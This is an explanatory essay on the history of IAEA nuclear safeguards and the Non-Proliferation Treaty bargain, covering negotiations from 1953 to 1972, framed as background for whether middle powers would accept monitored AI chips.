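# What non-nuclear states gained and lost by accepting nuclear safeguards, and whether middle powers would accept monitored AI chips

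## What nuclear safeguards are and what a state hands over when it accepts them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting rules, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Countries began to accept them in the 1950s as a condition of buying reactors and fuel. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires them for every member except the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty classes those five as nuclear-weapon states and lets them keep their arsenals. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and has opened its nuclear industry to foreign inspectors.

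Some governments and researchers now propose selling advanced AI chips on terms comparable to nuclear safeguards, with buyers agreeing to checks on where the chips are or what they are running. An importing country would want to know what inspected states gained and lost under nuclear safeguards.

### Why a power programme and a weapons programme overlap

Reactors and bombs use the same two elements, uranium and plutonium, and the main difference is how far a country processes the material. Mined uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapon designers want around 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share, now mostly in gas centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium from reactor grade to weapon grade. Well over half of the separation work for a bomb is done by the time the uranium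 reaches 5 percent.

As a reactor burns uranium fuel, a little of the uranium turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a plant dissolves the rods and separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess to make fresh fuel, but separated plutonium can also be used in a weapon. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister whose United Nations resolutions led towards the NPT, warned in 1959 that power reactors being built in states without nuclear weapons would produce plutonium as a by-product. According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), he also warned that these states' governments would find it increasingly hard to resist domestic pressure to produce nuclear weapons.

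Even a state with honest intentions holds a good deal it could use for a bomb if it enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel at home. It holds very little if it imports its fuel and ships the spent rods abroad.

### What inspectors do

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and answers to its member states through a Board of Governors. Its statute gives it two somewhat conflicting jobs, which are to spread nuclear technology and to make sure its help is not used for military purposes. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out over 3,000 field verification activities across more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

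Most of the work is bookkeeping. Under the model agreements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), operators keep records of all the nuclear material they hold, and the state reports to the Agency from those records. For each zone of a plant, the operator works out what ought to be there and then measures what is there. The gap has a name, "material unaccounted for":

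material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Inspectors compare the facility's accounting records with the state's reports, measure some of the material themselves, check the operator's instruments and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether material has been disturbed between visits, so inspectors don't have to recount what hasn't been touched.

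The rules scale this effort to the danger of the material using a unit called the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Enriched uranium counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of 4 percent reactor fuel therefore comes to 1.6 effective kilograms, while 25 kilograms at 90 percent comes to about 20.

Accounting works well for sealed fuel rods, which an inspector can count, but less well for liquids and powders. *International Nuclear Controls* (Sokolski 2025), a lecture by a long-standing critic of civil plutonium, lists accounting failures, including one at a Japanese pilot reprocessing plant where first 206 kilograms of plutonium and later 59 were unaccounted for. There is no evidence that Japan diverted any of it, but the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so even the lower figure would be enough for about seven.

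How much of a country inspectors cover depends on which agreement it has signed. The three models are known by the numbers of the IAEA circulars that contain them.

| Model | What the state declares | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific safeguards (INFCIRC/66, 1960s) | The plants and materials listed in the agreement, and nuclear material made with them | Those plants and materials only |
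| Comprehensive safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153, 1971) | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and the design of the plants that hold it | Routinely, agreed "strategic points" in declared plants; elsewhere by special inspection, after consulting the state |
| Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540, 1997), on top of an existing agreement | Also mines, fuel-cycle research, equipment manufacture and exports, every building on a nuclear site, ten-year plans | Any place on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice; other declared locations; further places the IAEA picks for environmental samples |

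The big legal step was from the first row to the second, because a state under item-specific safeguards can run an uninspected plant next door to an inspected one. The step to the third row addresses a different worry, that a state might declare everything at its known sites and build something else elsewhere. Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. The state may ask for managed access, which lets it cover or close off anything secret as long as the inspectors can still settle their question.

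The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, which cover civil material at selected facilities, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

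### What the treaty requires of each class of state

The International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reprints the NPT's eleven articles, six of which set out the parties' obligations. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them. Article III requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. It also bars both classes of state from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

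Article IV applies to all parties. It says that nothing in the treaty affects their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with Articles I and II", and it commits them to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Lawyers and diplomats have disputed each of these phrases, mostly because of enrichment and reprocessing, which the article does not mention. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) draws on thirty years in the US State Department and concludes that the treaty generally permits both processes under safeguards, as long as they are not used to make weapons, but does not oblige any state to sell them. American negotiators told other delegations the same thing during the negotiations, and amendments to spell out a right to fuel-cycle technology failed.

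The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* draws a stronger conclusion from the same failed amendments. Sokolski, summarising an article written with Sharon Squassoni, argues that no such right exists, and that officials under George W. Bush and Obama were "dead wrong" to concede one to Iran. The difference between a right and a permission matters when a supplier asks a customer to give up enrichment, because the customer will want compensation for giving up a right and may get none for giving up a permission.

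Article VI commits each party, including the five, to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. In a debate at the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued that the five are in breach because their arms control talks are not disarmament talks. Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, replied that the article calls for negotiation but does not prescribe particular steps.

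Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

### What a state can gain and lose

The clearest gain for a non-nuclear-weapon state is access to technology and fuel. Goodman reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than rising prices, population and membership would explain. That is still small compared with the price of one power reactor, and most nuclear trade happens through contracts between governments and companies. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and 31 have it today. Goodman thinks the NPT helped drive the growth in assistance, which is plausible because donors gave extra money for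 treaty members. It is harder to tell how much the treaty contributed to the spread of reactors.

Assurance about neighbours is less visible and may be worth more. Norman Wulf, who ran US policy on the NPT around 2000, gives an example in the Arms Control Association's *Misinterpreting the NPT*. Before the 1995 conference to decide how long the treaty would last, a West African official told the Americans why his country should want it to be permanent. His government was not worried about its neighbours' nuclear plans then, he said, but could not know whether that would still be true in 25 years.

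The remaining gain is standing, meaning how others treat a state once they regard its nuclear programme as peaceful. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026, says safeguards help create good conditions for nuclear cooperation. Standing can also give a state a say in the rules. Wulf counted 41 non-nuclear-weapon states and five nuclear-weapon states among the 2011 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporters that agrees conditions for nuclear sales.

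A state that accepts safeguards puts its commercial secrets at risk, because inspectors learn the layout of a plant and how much nuclear material passes through it. The model comprehensive safeguards agreement binds the IAEA to confidentiality and lets the state reject individual inspectors and keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises, but the operator still has to trust inspectors not to disclose what they learn. Safeguards also take money and staff time. The IAEA and a member state each bear their own expenses, so the state pays for its national accounting system and for the people who escort inspectors.

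States also lose some freedom to develop the fuel cycle, though this loss is harder to define. The treaty does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, but suppliers press states to forgo them. Goodman notes that when Bush proposed in 2004 to guarantee fuel to countries that renounced both, some of the intended beneficiaries suspected an attempt to take away a right.

Non-nuclear states gave up equal status when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* highlights an early protest by Argentina's diplomats, who called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". The inspection rules are also unequal. According to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs the Additional Protocol must accept all of its measures, while the nuclear-weapon states and the three states outside the treaty may choose which measures to accept.

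Finally, the state gives up the option of building nuclear weapons. This was a real sacrifice for an industrial state with its own physicists and fuel plants, but a small one for a country with no reactors and no prospect of building a bomb. A state can regain the option by withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X.

### Whether the treaty is a bargain at all

The usual account describes these gains and losses as a "grand bargain". In 2026, after the third NPT Review Conference in a row ended without an agreed document, NTI, a Washington non-profit, said that non-nuclear-weapon states forgo the bomb in exchange for access to peaceful technology and a commitment from nuclear-weapon states to disarm. On this reading, the treaty has three equal pillars: non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament.

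Joyner made the legal case for it in a 2011 book. The superpowers' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation. Articles IV and VI were added once the states without weapons joined the negotiation, and without those articles there would have been no treaty. Joyner concludes that these states accepted the treaty in return for the two articles and that its three pillars are "presumptively equal", so policies that favour one at the expense of the others can be unlawful.

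In a review for the Arms Control Association, Wulf accepts Joyner's history but rejects the conclusion. Wulf argues partly from the treaty's wording. Its title mentions only non-proliferation, Articles I and II are flat prohibitions, and Articles IV and VI use qualified language such as "facilitate" and "pursue negotiations". Wulf's stronger objection is that Joyner treats non-proliferation as a favour to the five nuclear-weapon states. If a country joined mainly because its neighbours would too, then renouncing the bomb was part of what it wanted, and the rest was, in Wulf's phrase, "icing on the cake".

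In *The Structure and Future of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Ford (2018), by then a US assistant secretary of state, criticized the "three pillars" metaphor. He traced it to a 1984 American proposal to split the review conference into three committees, and said it came into use about ten years later. The phrase is older than that, since Sokolski quotes Italy's delegate saying at the 1975 Review Conference that the treaty "rested on three pillars". But the delegate meant a balance between the duties of the two classes of state, a balance in their security, and a balance in their technological opportunities, so the phrase seems to have acquired its present meaning later.

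The principles that a 1965 General Assembly resolution laid down for negotiating the treaty included an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, according to the summary by Herrera and Credi (2025) in *Nuclear Weapons 2*. The treaty's mandate therefore doesn't settle whether stopping proliferation came first, though Ford has cited it as proof that it did. Some doubts about the bargain also come from outside Washington. Cronberg questions whether one ever existed, arguing that non-proliferation has taken priority over the treaty's other two pillars and weakened the will to disarm.

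Wulf and Ford have the stronger argument about the treaty's wording, though both have served a nuclear-weapon state that benefits from their reading. If the three promises are equal terms of a contract, a government that sees no disarmament, or that cannot buy the technology it wants, has grounds to refuse any further inspection. Otherwise, it has only a political complaint. Wulf concedes that most parties now treat the pillars as equal, and calls keeping them in balance a "political imperative" whatever the law requires. Governments asked to accept more inspectors have tended to base their arguments on what they believe they were promised.

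## 1953 to 1968: reactor sales with inspections, and the bargain written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that countries share nuclear materials for peaceful use through a new international agency. A 1946 American law had banned all exchange of nuclear information with other states, so Congress had to pass a new law in 1954 before the government could sign cooperation agreements. By April 1957, the United States had signed agreements with 37 countries.

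The programme, which became known as Atoms for Peace, also had a military purpose. *The Evolution of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues, 2000) explains that the US government feared the Soviet Union would soon have enough uranium and plutonium for a surprise knock-out attack. If both superpowers gave material to the agency, the Soviet arsenal would grow more slowly. Little came of the plan. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material, and Britain offered 20.

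### Why India objected to the agency's safeguards

Eight governments drafted the IAEA's statute in 1955. Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined them for the second draft, and 82 states met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to settle the text. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, write in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the states spent about half of their debates on safeguards.

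A country became subject to inspection only when it took the agency's help with a project, not when it joined. Under the strict terms of that help, the agency could approve the reactor's design, demand records and reports, and control the chemical processing of the spent fuel. Its inspectors would have access "at all times" to whatever places, data and people they needed to account for the material. The United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had their own material and were unlikely ever to ask for help, so the rules would bind their customers but not them.

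The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, attacked the idea of controlling only recipients. He said such controls fell mainly on underdeveloped countries and violated their sovereignty. He thought controls would be meaningful only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons that also covered suppliers. The Soviet Union still voted for the statute.

India had more detailed objections. It wanted each project agreement to set its own safeguards, which could then be lighter than the statute's. It also wanted inspectors to account only for the fissionable material the agency had supplied, and not for natural uranium or any plutonium the reactor produced. France took India's side on natural uranium. India also objected to the agency's power to decide what happened to the plutonium. Its delegates argued that the board could use this power indefinitely to hold back other countries' development for political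 or economic reasons. The Americans replied that plutonium had hardly any peaceful use yet, so under India's proposal many countries would end up with stocks of potential bomb material.

The conference compromised on the plutonium. A state could keep, under safeguards, whatever it could use "for research or in reactors, existing or under construction". It had to deposit the rest with the agency, which would return it when the state had a use for it. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that very little plutonium would qualify at first. India won no concession on natural uranium and never submitted its proposal for lighter agreements as an amendment. The delegates then approved the statute unanimously.

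India had given up less than this suggests, because the statute did not apply to a country that got its reactors elsewhere, and other suppliers might ask for less.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, persuaded Canada not to insist on a formal safeguards agreement for CIRUS, a research reactor it was supplying, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*. In 1958 Prime Minister Nehru approved a plant to recover plutonium from the reactor's fuel. India used CIRUS plutonium in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

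Bhabha had less success when India invited bids for a full-sized power station. A confidential British record of conversation, *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), describes him accepting that safeguards on nuclear material had merit but questioning the need for them on hardware. India reasoned that a reactor cannot make a bomb without a steady supply of fuel. But if safeguards covered only the imported fuel, the owner could later load the reactor with home-produced uranium and keep the plutonium away from inspectors. The British replied that they and the Americans had decided to insist on safeguards for both material and hardware. Bhabha asked whether this would deter some companies from bidding. Because the two governments were acting together, he could no longer use an offer from one to get easier terms from the other.

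Most early sales took place under bilateral agreements like the ones Washington had signed. These gave American inspectors much the same powers as the IAEA's statute gave the agency's inspectors. They were a better deal for the buyer because the United States generally promised fuel for at least five years, while countries contributing material to the agency initially committed it for one. The more recent agreements also provided for talks on handing the inspections over to the IAEA, and either side could end the agreement if the talks failed. Bechhoefer and Stein expected some buyers to prefer international inspectors to American ones.

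Fischer, who was the IAEA's director of external relations from 1957 to 1977, recalled that for several years the agency had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard. Some material changed hands without inspection. The IAEA applied its first safeguards in 1959, to Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. It adopted general rules in 1961 for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat and extended them to larger reactors in 1964. During these years the United States began to transfer its inspection duties to the agency.

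In 1958 the six members of the European Communities set up Euratom, a joint nuclear organisation with its own inspectors, and the United States agreed to supply these countries under Euratom's safeguards. Bailey and colleagues point out that this kept the IAEA out of the one region outside the United States where nuclear power was about to become important. West Germany and Italy therefore already helped to run an inspection system when the treaty negotiations began, and they saw no reason to exchange it for inspection by outsiders.

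### From the Irish resolution to an "acceptable balance"

Sokolski recounts that Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, argued that countries without nuclear weapons would be safer if the weapons did not spread, and did not think they needed anything in return for forgoing them. Aiken conceded that they might think it discriminatory to open their plants to inspection when the nuclear powers did not, but said they ought to welcome it as a trial run for verifying the superpowers' disarmament. The General Assembly adopted his resolution in 1961.

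In the same year Sweden proposed asking governments on what conditions they would renounce the bomb, which implied they might want something in return. Sixty-two governments replied in 1962. Most wanted specific neighbours, or their whole region, to make the same promise. Several, including Italy, also wanted the superpowers to halt their build-up. The replies support Norman Wulf's argument that many states saw non-proliferation as a benefit in itself, at least at this early stage.

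Non-nuclear states raised their demands while the superpowers argued about NATO. The United States wanted a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed it. Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, describes the compromise in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003). The Americans dropped the fleet proposal, and the Soviets stopped objecting to American warheads in West Germany as long as American personnel kept control of them.

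The General Assembly had already set conditions for the treaty in Resolution 2028 of November 1965, which called for a treaty without loopholes and with an "acceptable balance" of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty also had to be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons altogether. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, other governments measured them against these conditions in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, while Washington talked to its NATO allies separately.

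### Article III: inspection and the fear of losing business

The negotiators were thinking mainly of industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had the skills to build a bomb and hoped to export reactors. Companies in these countries feared that foreign inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors, and that American and British firms would escape the expense and disruption of inspection because their governments already had the bomb. In January 1967 Gunther Diehl, the planning director of the West German foreign ministry, told American officials of his "serious concern" that the treaty would make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes the American memorandum of the meeting, and also cites a historian's description of Italy's first reaction to the American draft as "visceral resentment".

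Euratom was the most contentious issue. The Soviet Union did not trust West Europeans to inspect one another and wanted the IAEA to do the inspections instead. The negotiators spent much of 1967 on this and settled it early in 1968 through the wording of Article III, under which states make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The Euratom countries could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors. The Soviets got a role for the IAEA in Western Europe, but the negotiators put off deciding how much of the inspection work it would do there.

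Article III also promises that safeguards will not hamper economic or technological development. The preamble endorses research into checking the flow of material with instruments at "certain strategic points", an idea the West Germans favoured because it meant fewer inspectors walking around a plant. Neither passage limits what an inspector may see, but industrial states could cite both when the detailed rules came up for negotiation in 1970.

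The United States and Britain responded to the complaint about unequal competition with voluntary offers, outside the treaty, to accept inspections themselves. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to American nuclear plants, except those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer within days. The Soviet Union did not. Inspecting civil reactors could not stop a country with its own bomb factories from making weapons. The offers were meant to create what Bailey and colleagues call "equality of misery", so that an American manufacturer could no longer tell customers that its plants were free of inspectors while its German rival's were not.

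### Articles IV and V: technology, including explosives

Developing countries worried less about losing an export market than about never acquiring the technology. India claimed a right to "unrestricted" development of nuclear energy. Brazil's delegate told the Geneva committee in May 1967 that his country must develop it "in every form". Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear power programmes, were just as insistent, according to Sokolski.

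Non-nuclear states obtained Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not require any supplier to sell a particular plant or keep its terms unchanged. This gap probably seemed smaller at the time than it does now. The United States was promoting reactors abroad and was enthusiastic about "fast breeders", which run on plutonium, so a government in 1968 had little reason to expect that suppliers would soon refuse to export the technology for separating plutonium.

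Brazil and India also wanted to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering. American officials had promoted the idea for years as a way to dig canals and mines. But the same devices could destroy a city, so the superpowers refused to let other countries build them. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states would carry out the explosions for them instead. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that nobody ever applied. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives.

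The history of Article V suggests that even a sincere promise can turn out to be worthless if the technology fails to deliver the expected benefits. It also suggests that nobody in 1968 knew much about the value of what they were trading.

### Article VI: disarmament without a date

In 1965, India and Sweden proposed combining the non-proliferation treaty with measures to cap the superpowers' arsenals. Egypt asked for less, and its delegate said in March 1966 that the treaty should at least include a "formal and definite indication" of what the nuclear powers meant to do with their weapons. Sweden, which still had the option of building nuclear weapons, argued that a small country could renounce them only if the superpowers disarmed.

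American officials expected this demand. In a February 1967 background paper quoted by Onderco, they predicted that non-nuclear countries would object to a treaty of unlimited duration that did not commit the nuclear powers to halt the arms race within a set period. They proposed a review conference after five years, where these countries could ask whether the treaty was reducing tensions or merely preserving a nuclear monopoly.

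Article VI of the final text adds a duty to negotiate in good faith, and the preamble mentions an end to nuclear tests and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. But neither superpower accepted a timetable, a list of required agreements or a penalty for failing to reach them. The non-nuclear states got a commitment to negotiate and a regular opportunity to complain about the results, rather than the disarmament they had asked for.

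### Security guarantees: a resolution instead of a clause

West Germany and Italy could rely on NATO for protection from countries that had not given up the bomb. Non-aligned countries had no such alliance, and they asked for two guarantees: that the nuclear powers would never use nuclear weapons against them, and that they would get help if another country did. Brazil's delegate said in August 1967 that his public would never understand a government that gave up its means of defence without lasting assurances against nuclear blackmail.

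Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) traces how both promises dropped out of the text. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered a clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against parties that had none on their territory. This would have covered India but not West Germany, which hosted American warheads. Romania and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) proposed similar articles. The United States opposed nearly every ban on nuclear use, since NATO relied on the threat of it. Only Nigeria proposed an article on the promise of help. The nuclear powers maintained that the subject was too complicated for the treaty, and that the treaty itself would make non-nuclear states secure.

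They offered a Security Council resolution instead. Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968, recognised that the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the intention of certain states to help a victim that had joined the treaty. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. There was reason to doubt its value, because the Council already had a duty to respond to aggression and any permanent member could veto a response, including the one that had made the threat.

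Latin American countries did better through their own treaty. In 1967 they opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. It has a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise not to use such weapons against its members. The United States accepted the protocol, but the Soviet Union did not sign it until 1978.

### Article X: a 25-year term and a way out

The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty had no end date. Switzerland called a permanent commitment "hardly conceivable" in a field changing so quickly, and said that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear states failed to limit their weapons. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that would burst when circumstances changed.

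Italy proposed that the treaty last an unspecified number of years, then renew automatically for every country that did not give six months' notice. The Soviet Union would not agree to such an easy exit. The superpowers set the term at 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. West Germany had wanted a term of five to ten years. Tanzania complained that the 25-year term would keep developing countries in "comparative technological backwardness" for its duration. When Italy tried to bring its exit clause back, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent his Italian counterpart an irritated note saying that Washington had already met all of Italy's demands, and Italy went on to vote for the treaty.

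*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses this episode to test a general theory of why governments limit the length of agreements. When governments sign, they may not know how the agreement will divide the gains between them, and they find out only once it is in force. A cautious government will prefer a limited first term and a chance to adjust afterwards, even if renegotiating takes considerable time and effort. The limited term is less useful when outcomes vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement ("noise"). If a country's reactor exports collapse, for example, its government may be unable to tell whether the treaty was to blame.

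A simplified two-period version of the argument fits in one line. Both governments will want a short first term if

(r / 2) × σ⁴ / (σ² + τ²) > k

where σ² is the variance of the agreement's unknown effect on each of them, τ² is the variance of the noise, r measures how much they dislike risk, and k is the cost of renegotiating. The left-hand side is what they gain from learning. It rises with uncertainty about the agreement and falls with noise.

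Uncertainty was high in 1967, when nobody knew which countries would join, how inspection would work or whether nuclear power would be profitable. Koremenos's later *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested the theory on a random sample of international agreements and found that limited terms are more common where uncertainty is high. Onderco, who applies the argument to the NPT, reports from the same research that about half of security treaties have a limited term, with an average of five years. By that standard the NPT's 25-year term is very long, and it resulted more from Soviet resistance than from anyone's estimate of how long learning would take.

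The treaty also departs from the theory, in which governments use the end of the term to change the division of gains. The conference planned for 1995 could only decide how long the treaty would continue, and a majority could bind the rest. Sokolski explains that amending the text is nearly impossible because every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member of the IAEA's board must ratify a change. The fixed term instead gave non-nuclear states a date on which the nuclear powers would need their votes.

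A government in serious trouble before then could use the withdrawal clause. Each state judges for itself whether events justify leaving, so nobody can legally stop it. But it has to state its reasons, and they must relate to the subject of the treaty. A country that merely found the treaty bad for business would have struggled to use the clause, which is presumably why Italy wanted a simpler one.

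### Why India and Brazil refused

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. China could therefore join with all the privileges of a nuclear power, or stay out and have no obligations. To join, India would have had to accept inspection everywhere and renounce the bomb for good. Its external affairs minister, M. C. Chagla, complained in April 1967 that restraint had left his country in "a much worse position than China". India also said existing nuclear arsenals were a far greater danger than the possible arrival of new nuclear powers.

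Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour. It objected that the treaty required it to give up peaceful nuclear explosives and offered no security guarantees, and it saw the treaty as a way to protect the monopoly of the countries that already had the bomb.

Sokolski is sceptical of both, because both were working on a weapons option at the time. India had privately decided in 1965 to develop a "peaceful" explosive, which is a good reason to doubt that a better Article IV or VI would have persuaded it to join. But Sweden also had a weapons option and made much the same complaints about disarmament, and it joined. Security assurances may explain part of the difference. Onderco notes that the United States gave credible assurances to European countries, including some outside NATO, such as Sweden. India had only a Security Council resolution. According to Bunn, Pakistan would not join without India,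 so India's refusal kept Pakistan out too. Israel also stayed out.

### What a signatory could expect in 1968

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other states signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. A small country with no reactors had almost nothing for inspectors to look at, and its neighbours would be under the same ban on acquiring nuclear weapons if they joined. It could hope for technical help and cheap electricity, but it had no contract for either.

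An industrial country was taking a larger risk. It could reasonably expect to keep buying American fuel and building its own fuel plants, because suppliers raised no general objection to such plants in 1968 and the treaty did not forbid them. It could also expect the superpowers to start talks about their missiles, and they did agree on their first limits in 1972. It had much less reason to expect disarmament, since both had refused to set a date for it.

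A non-nuclear state that signed the treaty could not know how inspection would work inside its plants, because nobody had written the rules. The treaty did not bind a country until it ratified, and Bunn records that many governments, including American allies in Western Europe, did not ratify until they were satisfied with the inspection rules.

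## 1970 to 1972: industrial states limit what inspectors may see

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, most of the countries that had ratified it had about two years to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Nobody had yet written one, and the Agency's item-specific safeguards covered too little to satisfy the treaty. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to work out the terms. About 50 states took part, and they met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard 2016).

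The committee produced INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972).

### Why the industrial states could hold out

In *Safeguards*, a set of recollections by five of the negotiators, West Germany's representative, Ungerer (1971), describes three groups on the committee. Countries that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted to finish quickly, and some would have been happy to use the existing rules. Countries with large industries had signed but would not ratify until they were satisfied with the inspection terms. Countries that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying for inspections of other countries.

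The countries in a hurry therefore had little to inspect compared with those that could wait. A treaty without West Germany, Italy and Japan would have left out several of the states most capable of building a bomb.

These states also felt that they had already given up enough. In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1980), Goldschmidt, the chairman of the IAEA's board, points out that under Atoms for Peace a country accepted inspection in return for a reactor or fuel. Under the NPT, it had to give up the bomb and also accept permanent inspection of everything. West Germany also had new technology to protect. In the week the treaty entered into force, it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium jointly in centrifuges.

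### Strategic points

The most important limit was on where inspectors could go. It built on the idea of "strategic points" in the treaty's preamble. According to Shaker, the idea was West German, and a research centre at Karlsruhe was developing the technology for it.

Under the model agreement, the strategic points are the places where inspectors can check the operator's measurements or install seals and cameras. In a reprocessing plant, one such point is where purified plutonium comes out of the process. On a routine inspection, inspectors may see only these points and the accounts. A state can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors see what goes in and comes out but don't need to see the step itself.

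The negotiators gave different accounts of who would choose these points. Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA would define them jointly. Myron Kratzer, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Agency would select them. In the text, the Agency identifies the points when it examines the plant's design, but they go into "subsidiary arrangements" that it has to negotiate with the state. A state gains little by delaying these talks, because until they are finished, inspectors checking its initial declaration can go wherever the declaration or their own inspections indicate there is nuclear material.

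Some nuclear material stays outside safeguards. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so inspectors don't check mines and ore mills. Ungerer counted this as a benefit for developing countries whose only nuclear activity was mining. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as powering a ship. It must tell the Agency how much material it is withdrawing, but the Agency has no right to approve the military project or learn its secrets.

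### Accounts, secrets and visitors

The model agreement relies mainly on each state's own accounts, which the IAEA checks. Kratzer explained that if the Agency had kept the accounts itself, it would have needed far more staff and intruded more on the plants. But the Agency kept the right to make independent measurements, because otherwise its conclusions would have depended on the word of the country under inspection.

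Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, thought occasional visits by people might not be the most reliable source of information. He wanted a statistical system that would deter diversion by making detection likely, and did not want safeguards to become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". The text included most of the principles he cared about.

The agreement binds the Agency to confidentiality and restricts it to the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff. If they want a tank emptied or a sample taken, they have to ask the operator. State officials may accompany them throughout. Exporters notify the Agency of a shipment only after they have signed the contract, and the Agency may not delay the shipment.

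The state can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA's director general proposes each inspector by name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can refuse without giving a reason, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. A government could use this power to keep out a citizen of a country with a rival nuclear industry. If repeated refusals hamper inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board.

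The Agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others. The notice must include the inspectors' names and the places they will visit. The Agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, as a random check, but whenever practicable it should tell the state in advance the general periods when it expects to make announced and unannounced visits.

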